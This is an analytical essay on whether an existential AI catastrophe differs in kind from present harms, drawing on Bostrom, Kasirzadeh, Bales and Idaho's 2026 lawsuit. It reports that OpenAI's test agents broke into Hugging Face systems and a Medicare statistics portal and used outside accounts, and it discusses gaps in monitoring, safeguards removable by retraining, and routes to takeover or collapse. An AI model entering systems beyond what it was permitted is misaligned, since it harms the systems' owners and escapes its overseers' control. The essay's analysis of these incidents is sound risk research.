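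People often shorten the argument to the claim that present harms are recoverable and catastrophe is not, so the two differ in kind. This is valid only if "recoverable" means the same thing for present harms as it does for catastrophe.

If "recoverable" means that the developer can restore its system, then the harm to the woman who got bad tax advice from an open-weight model counts as unrecoverable, like human extinction, because the developer can't recall the model. Yet the tax office refunded her penalty. If it means that the victim can be made whole, many present harms are not recoverable, such as the loss of a liver to a death cap mushroom. If it means that society can recover, then present harms are recoverable and catastrophe is not, but that conclusion is only about society and doesn't imply that a bereaved family's loss is recoverable.

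The mistake is easy to make because each half sounds right by itself. A speaker can support the first half with a fact about a developer, such as OpenAI's one-day rollback in April 2025, and the second with a fact about society, for example that nobody would survive extinction. A listener may then conclude that the people injured by the faulty model have also recovered.

Loose vocabulary makes this more likely. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They cite the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as an example among those who warn of extinction, and say that Joy Buolamwini, one of the critics, moves between lethal weapons, fatal outcomes for individuals and structural violence without clearly separating them.

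### Three versions of the claim

For many victims, present harms cannot be undone. A bank can refund a stolen deposit, and the owner of a leaked access token can cancel it. But nobody can bring back Adam Raine or Bowen Wan, whatever the courts decide about the causes of their deaths, or make an employer forget that a man has HIV. Critics who point to such cases are right, but few careful writers have claimed otherwise, and Bostrom himself listed death as terminal.

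Present harms are certainly small compared with extinction, but that is a difference of degree. If deaths are added one at a time, from one to eight billion, almost none of them changes what kind of event it is. The exceptions come at the very end, and they matter because too few people remain for humanity to continue.

Present harms may even be large in total. In the earlier example, a one per cent rise in suicides among ChatGPT's users would mean 720 extra deaths a year. Over 14 years that would be 10,080 deaths, more than in an attack that killed ten thousand people. Nobody knows whether the true effect is close to one per cent, or whether ChatGPT increases suicides at all.

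A difference of degree can be enormous. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. At least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length could then lie ahead. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives in expectation. Someone who accepts this calculation can prioritize preventing extinction because of its scale alone, without claiming that it differs in kind from other harms.

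But the calculation depends on Bostrom's explicit assumptions that lives usually have positive value, that the values of separate lives add up, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. Many philosophers reject at least one of these assumptions.

**"After present harms someone can still correct the course."** This version of the claim holds. After Adam Raine's death, his father testified to the Senate, his parents sued OpenAI, and ten states later brought their own cases against the company. Those efforts may be slow or inadequate, but the people making them are alive and have institutions to work through. An event that ended people's ability to correct course would differ in kind from other harms, because it would remove their means of reducing all the others.

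Few events would do that. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, separate four outcomes that people tend to run together:

- extinction;
- near-extinction, in which the population is drastically smaller for thousands of years;
- loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny;
- loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

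They count the first three as existential and leave out loss of control alone. The grouping changes if the test is whether anyone can correct the course. People might live pleasantly under AI systems that governed them forever, but they couldn't change how they were governed, so a permanent loss of control belongs with extinction. Near-extinction might not, if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

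Bostrom quotes a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the war that kills everyone also ends the rest of human history. Most people think the opposite. If the surviving one per cent could rebuild, almost eight billion deaths would count as recoverable, just as one death would, because people could still correct course. Recoverability in this sense depends only on whether people would have another chance, so anyone who uses it to measure how bad an event is will go badly wrong.

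### Five cases

The table applies the three kinds of recovery to five cases. Its entries describe what is possible, though a developer or government may fail to do it.

| Case | Developer-side recovery | Victim-side recovery | Society-wide recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user dies after following a chatbot's advice | Yes, if the model is hosted | No | Yes |
| A chatbot leaks a man's diagnosis | Usually, for the product and the company's own copies | In part, if few people saw it | Yes |
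| A swindler uses a model to steal savings | Yes, if the model is hosted | Yes or in part, if someone repays the money in time | Yes |
| An attack planned with a model kills ten thousand people | Yes, if the model is hosted | No, for the dead | Yes |
| Human extinction | No | No | No |

The attack has the same entries as the single death. After it, the developer could withdraw the model, though the attackers might switch to an open-weight one. The country could investigate, prosecute and pass new laws. Ten thousand deaths would exceed the statutory thresholds and meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The attack would also overwhelm hospitals and leave far more people bereaved. These are strong reasons to take much greater precautions against the attack than against a single death, but they concern scale rather than kind.

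An attack that society survives might even prompt a correction that smaller harms had not. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that people who hope for a ban on more powerful AI should be ready to use accidents to win one. That strategy requires survivors who can argue for the ban, and it does not help the people the accident killed.

A permanent loss of control would be a "no" in the final column even if nobody died. An attack that doesn't cross the line by itself could also lead to something that might, such as a nuclear war.

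### How much correction can save

Suppose faulty chatbots kill 100 people in one year, and developers then learn enough each year to halve the number of deaths. The total is

100 + 50 + 25 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − ½) = 200.

Without learning, 100 people would die every year, or 5,000 in 50 years. Correction saves about 4,800 of them, which is a very good reason to do it, but it does not bring back the 200 who still die. Even a perfect fix at the end of the first year would leave 100 people dead.

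More generally, if D people die in the first year and each later year's deaths are a fraction r of the previous year's, the total over all years is D ÷ (1 − r). If developers learn slowly and cut deaths by only a tenth each year, r is 0.9, and 100 deaths in the first year lead to a total of 1,000.

The sum also assumes that the number of users stays the same. If that number doubled every year while each user's risk halved, 100 people would die every year and the total would grow without limit. ChatGPT's user base grew at roughly this rate in 2025, which shows that such growth is possible for a while.

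Now suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of an event that makes all further correction impossible. The chance of avoiding it for n years is 0.99ⁿ, or about 60.5 per cent for 50 years and 36.6 per cent for a century. If the yearly chance never falls, the event will almost certainly happen eventually. Correction limited the deaths from chatbots to at most 200, but it can't help after this event, because the event happens only once.

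The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration. In 2012 Bostrom reported that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century, not only from AI, were fairly typical among people who had studied the question. He warned that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. Spread evenly over a hundred years, they come to 0.1 to 0.22 per cent a year, or an 89 to 95 per cent chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe for 50 years.

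If people could halve the 1 per cent risk every year, as the developers halved the deaths, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 98 per cent. But this would be difficult, because investigators can learn from a hundred deaths, while years without a catastrophe teach them little. The chance of 50 years without one is 60.5 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and 95.1 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. So even half a century of safety would raise the odds of the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.6.

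People must therefore learn from weaker systems, from theory and from near misses. Ord describes a near miss on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when American warships dropped warning charges around a Soviet submarine. Its captain, who had no radio contact and thought war might have begun, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. On the other three submarines in the group, the consent of those two officers would have been enough to launch, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and refused. Ord writes that the episode came to light only recently, so for decades most people could not have learned from it.

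OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a more encouraging example, because the company learned from a failure that people survived and applied the lesson to more dangerous systems. Yudkowsky and OpenAI disagree mainly about whether such lessons will still hold for systems far more capable than today's. The discontinuity claim cannot settle that disagreement, since both sides accept that nobody could learn from extinction.

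*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that people would have plenty of warning before an AI catastrophe, because AI depends on them for its power, chips and raw materials. It says that a superintelligent system would need humanity until the whole supply chain was automated, and that each major step towards that would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. If this is right, the yearly chance of catastrophe is low and people would see it rising. But the argument is about how likely catastrophe is, and does not affect whether it differs in kind from other harms. It also assumes that somebody is watching at the checkpoints, and OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face.

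### Why should the survivors' ability to learn rank the losses?

A woman who dies because of a chatbot's advice loses her whole life, and she would lose no more if everyone else died the same day. It can seem callous to treat her death as a lesser kind of loss because other people survive to learn from it.

Some critics of Bostrom make a similar complaint. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that he set the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", which excludes events that cause mass suffering but do not end humanity. Bostrom invited this criticism when he wrote in 2002 that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and epidemics were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", although he did call them tragic for the people immediately affected. A person who has lost a child has no obligation to adopt the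 perspective of humankind as a whole.

A defender can reply that the discontinuity claim is about which dangers people may approach by trial and error, and does not rank people's losses. Similarly, a surgeon may say that she can repeat one operation if it fails but has only one chance at another. She is explaining why the second needs more preparation, but she does not imply that a failure of the first would hurt the patient less.

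I think this reply succeeds, but a defender who relies on it can't also say that extinction is worse because nobody could correct it. To say extinction is worse, the defender would need a further view about value, such as Bostrom's assumption that the values of lives add up. The philosopher John Taurek rejected that assumption in 1977, arguing that different people's suffering does not combine into a larger sum that somebody undergoes.

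The New York Review of Books reviewer found Ord's case for caring about the long-term future incomplete, and notes that Ord admits he once took comfort in the thought that the destruction of humanity might not be bad at all, since merely possible people cannot suffer. Someone who still believes this will reject Parfit's comparison of the two wars, but should agree that extinction would kill about eight billion existing people and leave nobody to correct course.

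The ability to correct mistakes also matters to many of the bereaved, even though it restores nothing to them. Adam Raine's father asked OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o for the sake of other families, a request that made sense only because someone could still act on it. The victims' objection is right that what survivors learn does not make a death any less serious, but that does not make the survivors' ability to learn unimportant.

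### Does the claim distract people from present harm?

The claim does not imply that present harm deserves less effort. Even when a harm can be corrected, someone has to correct it, and every year of delay adds victims.

Bostrom's own advice comes closer to permitting neglect. In the 2012 paper he proposes maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He thinks existential risk should dominate whenever people act out of "impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", and warns against wasting limited altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". But he calls maxipok a rule of thumb at best and accepts that there are other moral ends.

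The restriction to impersonal concern is important. A donor choosing between charities may act out of such concern, but a company whose product injures a customer owes something to that particular customer, as a careless driver does to the pedestrian he hits. The driver could not meet that obligation by donating to asteroid research, however many lives the research might save.

Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people in practice is an empirical question. The argument that it does became prominent in 2023, after AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An editorial in *Nature* then told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as recounted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial.

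Richards and colleagues explain the worry most fully. Governments can pass only so many laws in a year, researchers have limited time, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Rules made with extinction in mind might also get in the way of other rules. For example, limits on publishing models could make it harder for a rogue AI to emerge, but they could also make AI systems less transparent or protect monopolies. They don't want research on extinction to stop, but they object to making it a global priority.

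Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make the public less concerned about current harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms.

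This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about privacy or bias. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because a minister with time for only one bill has to choose between dangers, while a participant can worry more about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

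Swoboda and colleagues examined each step of the institutional argument. As they reconstruct it, talk of existential risk distracts from present harm by attracting investment to AI, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, and turning companies' and politicians' attention to the future. They found these causal links weak. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry about existential risk. More investment could also pay for work on present problems. These are fair criticisms of the argument as people usually make it, but institutions may still have been distracted.

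Critics can point, for example, to OpenAI's response when Florida asked it to keep minors off ChatGPT. The company answered with its pause in training, a measure against a different danger. But a company that had never thought about catastrophe might have done no more for teenagers. Researchers could learn more by comparing how regulators and AI companies divided their staff and budgets before and after the surge of attention in 2023.

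Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped to organise the 2023 statement, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that we don't have to choose between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe, because the two have common causes. Nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, and competition pushes organisations to use them without enough checks. The Dutch tax authority, for example, relied on risk profiles made with AI when it wrongly accused families of fraud and pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. Brauner and Chan think outside auditors could catch both such failures and, later, a system escaping human control.

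Their case is convincing for audits, but they admit that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. Making a laboratory more secure, for example, doesn't help a woman shown in fabricated sexual images, and a deadline for removing those images doesn't help prevent extinction. Where the measures differ, someone still has to decide how to divide the money between them. Present harms may also make an existential catastrophe more likely, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues, which would be another reason to spend some of the money on present harms.

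### Idaho's "irreparable harm"

Idaho, one of the states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, included both personal loss and a threat to civilisation in the "irreparable harm" it said the public had suffered. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes the state as listing "lost loved ones, disturbing cyberattacks, and now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

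In one respect the sentence repeats the confusion about recovery, because it uses one phrase for three very different situations. If the allegations are true, the deaths have happened and nobody can undo them. The cyberattacks have happened too, but their victims can restore systems from backups and change passwords, though they can't recall copied data. The collapse has not happened. So far the public has been exposed to the threat of it, which people can still remove. Collapse would be the least reparable harm on the list, but the threat of it may be the most reparable for now.

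The sentence also names "the public" as the victim throughout. That is natural for a state suing under consumer protection law, but a death first harms the person who died, and then the family.

Idaho corrects the confusion in another respect by applying "irreparable" to individual deaths, which it puts first, as well as to the fate of civilisation. OpenAI reserved "irrecoverable" for the latter. Bostrom would accept Idaho's usage, since he described both a person's death and an existential catastrophe as terminal. The same word can describe both as long as nobody infers that they need the same evidence or remedy. After a death, a court can examine chat logs and medical records, award damages, and order changes that protect other people. A court trying to prevent a collapse of civilisation would need evidence about what future models could do, and its order would be useful only if made beforehand.

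Idaho also had a reason to list the three together, since it blames them all on the same conduct. The states allege that OpenAI undermined safety for profit and misled people about its testing. This is close to Brauner and Chan's argument about common causes. It also suggests that concern about civilisation has not stopped at least one attorney general's office from acting on harm to children.

OpenAI answered mainly by describing its product, saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and had found nothing close to the July incident in its review of misaligned models. It also wants rules for the whole industry and "not just one company", according to Outlook India. Fortune adds that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous, and the watchdog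 Common Sense Media says some of its protections don't work as intended. If OpenAI is right, a judge has less reason to order further changes to ChatGPT, but the families Idaho mentions would still have lost the same people.

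## How sharp is the line between harm that can be corrected and harm that cannot?

The line is sharp at extinction, which would end all correction at once, but people can lose part of their ability to correct harm well before that. A developer gives up some of that ability by publishing a model's parameters. People lose more of it when an AI agent acts on another organisation's computers before anyone notices. Some philosophers argue that many smaller harms could together weaken the courts, regulators and companies that correct harm.

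### Copies that nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't patch or withdraw their copies. Someone who runs a model at home can leave out any output filter and retrain the model to refuse less.

Recent experiments suggest that safeguards added late in a model's training are often shallow, as several of the unlearning methods were. In 2025 O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried a deeper safeguard, filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data. Their models withstood far more retraining than models given safeguards later, but they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

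A developer can still publish a safer version and hope that people switch. But if 100,000 people have downloaded the old model, 5,000 will keep it even if 95 per cent switch, and anyone who wants it for fraud will probably be among them. The new version mainly protects people who were using the model in good faith, such as the woman who got the bad tax advice.

Websites that distribute models can stop offering a dangerous one, which makes it harder for new users to find. Large models also need computers that few people own, so many users run them through a hosting company, which can patch or remove its own copy. Neither measure affects a person who already has a copy of the model and a powerful enough computer.

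People can also strengthen the targets a criminal might attack with the model's help. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, companies can fix the flaws, and the same copy of the model may be less dangerous in five years than it is today. People cannot update the human body in the same way, so a model that gave expert help with a poison would stay dangerous for as long as the ingredients were easy to buy. Controlling the ingredients might be the better defence.

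Nobody can reverse an open-weight release, but its harm may shrink over time, and some of the victims may recover. The developer can correct every copy only before publication. It could offer the model as a hosted service for six months and look for serious faults before publishing the parameters. The delay would keep an option open in Sunstein's sense, but the developer would not learn from it what people might do with the model after retraining it.

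Open weights can also help people correct harm. When Hugging Face investigated an attack on its systems in July 2026, it first tried commercial hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it looked like an attack. The company then used an open-weight model on its own computers and did in hours what would usually take days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### The agents at Hugging Face

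The attackers were OpenAI's own agents. Over a weekend in July, they reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. It did not yet know whose agents they were, or whether they ran on a hosted or an open-weight model.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. KQED reports that Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to that test. OpenAI says its security team also noticed unusual activity internally. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can notice a problem on its own network before it knows who else it has affected. If the agents had run on an open-weight model on a stranger's computer, no developer would have had records to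 search, and Hugging Face might never have learned who was responsible.

Most of the technical damage was repairable. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the agents had reached partner or customer data. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased prototype involved.

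Nobody could undo the access itself, though how much that matters depends on who ends up with the information. A human thief would remember what he had read, but OpenAI can delete its records of the session and keep the prototype switched off. Its models were looking for the answers to a test. If OpenAI held every copy, deletion would nearly restore the earlier state. But OpenAI also found that the agents had used accounts on four other online services, one of them for storing data, so copies might exist outside its own computers. It said it would notify the services' owners directly.

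### The agent at the Medicare portal

On 28 July OpenAI said it had found no other activity by its models of that severity or scale. More than five weeks earlier, another of its agents had broken into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

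OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, the agent entered a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. (Some reports give the US date, 18 June.) OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's public tip-off address. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

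The agency confirmed the problem 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, and Services Australia took the last five. A better-staffed inbox would have saved a day or two, and a prompt message from OpenAI would have saved about a month. But the longest delay came before anyone knew about the breach, and the agency could have shortened it by detecting the breach itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to examine why the government's systems had missed it.

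The agent copied unpublished health statistics and internal files, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The statistics were totals, without information about individual patients. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and the government believed no personal data was involved.

Services Australia has permanently switched off the portal instead of restoring it, and is moving the public data to another government website, according to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*. This may be a better remedy than a repair, because knowledge of how the portal worked is of little use now that it is gone, just as a stolen access token is useless once its owner cancels it. The shutdown doesn't make the unpublished statistics less valuable, but their exposure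 seems to have harmed nobody. If the agent had copied patients' diagnoses instead, switching off the portal would have protected other patients, but it would not have made the copied diagnoses private again.

OpenAI says it has since become faster. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae, he said this let OpenAI tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of one case, but a fall from 83 days to two would be a large improvement. A faster response still would not prevent the access, since an agent can copy a file in seconds.

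### Decisive and accumulative risk

Hugging Face and the Australian government both survived these incidents easily. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that a long series of harms that society survives could still end in one that it does not. The paper contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* route, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Ord has this kind of event in mind when he describes existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event". On the *accumulative* route, smaller disruptions weaken society over a long period, until it collapses permanently after a shock that it could once have withstood.

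Both routes end in existential catastrophe, so the accumulative route doesn't contradict the claim that such a catastrophe differs in kind from present harm. But it casts doubt on a practical conclusion people might draw from that claim, that they can safely leave survivable harms to ordinary correction.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) develops a related account. He sets it in a fairly familiar world, in which no single actor dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. Someone who finds rogue superintelligence far-fetched could therefore still accept it. Bales argues only that the catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study, not that it is likely.

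The two accounts can be combined into four steps:

1. AI causes many separate harms, each of which society can survive.
2. The harms make one another worse.
3. Together they weaken the institutions that find and correct harm.
4. A shock that those institutions could once have handled causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

A hypothetical court can decide 100 cases a week and receives 90. If a cyberattack closes it for two weeks, 180 cases pile up. After it reopens, it has room for only ten of them a week on top of its new cases, so it needs 18 weeks to catch up. If AI-written fraud instead raises new cases to 99 a week, the court can still keep up and no backlog forms.

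But if the fraud comes first and the cyberattack follows, 198 cases pile up and the backlog shrinks by only one case a week, so the court needs 198 weeks, or nearly four years, to clear it. At 101 new cases a week, the court would never catch up, even without an attack. Each harm looked manageable by itself because the court had spare capacity, but the fraud used up most of that capacity without causing any visible failure.

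### The evidence for each step

The evidence for the first step is strong. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents and unemployment, though some of these worry him more for the future than for the present. When he finished the paper in February 2025, he called the cyber capabilities of language models rudimentary, but the events at Hugging Face have since made that description out of date. He also accepts that disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on election results by then.

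For the second step, Bales claims that the total harm will be much greater than the sum of what each harm would do alone. The court shows that this can happen, but not how often. Some effects may instead reduce the harm. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its models' activity in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so one incident may have helped expose another. Bales also leaves out the benefits of AI, such as better defence against cyberattacks, because he is interested in the worst cases. That is reasonable when exploring a danger, but it means his argument can't show whether AI will weaken institutions on balance.

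An ordinary cybercrime case is a small example of the third step. An attack on MediSecure, an Australian company that handled electronic prescriptions, exposed information about some 12.9 million people. According to Cyprus Mail, the scale of the breach eventually forced the company into administration, a form of insolvency. That left it in a poor position to help the people whose records it had held. But Australia still had its courts, its police and its other prescription services. None of the incidents described here has come close to causing the loss of the institutions that regulate companies, which would be very different from the loss of one company.

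Nobody has observed the fourth step. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage. Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, but no comparable figure exists for the strength of a society's institutions. Kasirzadeh suggests that people could set a critical threshold using past trends, expert judgment and regular monitoring, but leaves setting its value to other work. Without that value, nobody can tell whether present harms are bringing society closer to collapse or whether it could absorb them indefinitely.

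### Do shocks make societies stronger?

Societies often come out of a disaster better protected than before. After a severe smog killed thousands of people in London in 1952, Parliament passed the Clean Air Act of 1956. The court in the example could also become better protected by hiring judges. If it could decide 110 cases a week, it would reduce the backlog of 198 by 11 a week and clear it in 18 weeks, as quickly as it would have before the fraud.

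In November, the Australian government responded to the Medicare breach by accepting all the recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to make AI companies report misbehaving models and cyber incidents, and to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties, as The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report. Anthropic had also searched hundreds of millions of its records after the Hugging Face attack, and says it found no similar incidents on Australian sites.

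This is a serious objection, because the accumulative account needs harm to wear institutions down faster than people rebuild them. But one response doesn't show that people will always rebuild them fast enough. In September an Australian minister hoped to introduce AI safety bills before the end of 2026, but by November the government planned to introduce them in 2027. Until a law passes, companies can decide whether to report. Australia had also suffered a series of large data breaches before this one, from the telecoms company Optus in 2022 to Origin Energy in July 2026. Those breaches may have led to improvements that prevented others, but large breaches continued.

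The size and timing of the shocks probably matter more than their number. People can learn from a disaster if they have a few years before the next one and the money to act on what they learned. The smog left Parliament intact, with a single, visible cause to deal with. Ten different harms in one year might leave officials too busy with each emergency to prepare for the next.

Researchers could look for signs of strain without knowing where the threshold is. Ecologists studying lakes and forests treat slower recovery from small disturbances as a possible warning that a larger change is near. The court's recovery time likewise rose from 18 weeks to 198 while it was still deciding every new case. Governments could track how long courts take to clear a backlog, or how long hospitals take to resume normal work after a cyberattack. A steady rise over several years would support the accumulative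 account, though AI might not be the cause. Faster recovery while AI use grew would count against it.

### What correction needs

Harm can be corrected only if someone detects it, traces it to a cause (attribution), has the authority to change that cause, and has enough time to act before the damage is complete. The table shows how each case weakens these four conditions.

| Case | Detection | Attribution | Authority to act | Time |
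|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | The developer can't see private use | Often only the user has records | The developer has none over downloaded copies | Old copies remain usable, so defences have to last |
| Agents on outside systems | Weak unless someone is watching | Good if the developer keeps records | Divided between the developer and the system's owner | Often too short to prevent the access |
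| Accumulating harms | People see single harms more easily than the total | Many causes, none of them enough alone | Spread across many institutions | Possibly decades, but institutions may weaken meanwhile |

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for missing another, and different parties may meet different ones. By 12 August OpenAI knew that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, but it had authority only over the agent, not the portal. Services Australia had authority over the portal but didn't know there was anything to fix until its staff saw the email 30 days later. During that time, anyone else who discovered the same weakness could have used it, however well OpenAI controlled its own models.

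A duty to report quickly would help in such a case, because the information would reach people who can act on it. It would help less with an open-weight model, whose developer may never hear about an attack. For accumulating harms, governments would first have to decide what to measure and which office is responsible for the total.
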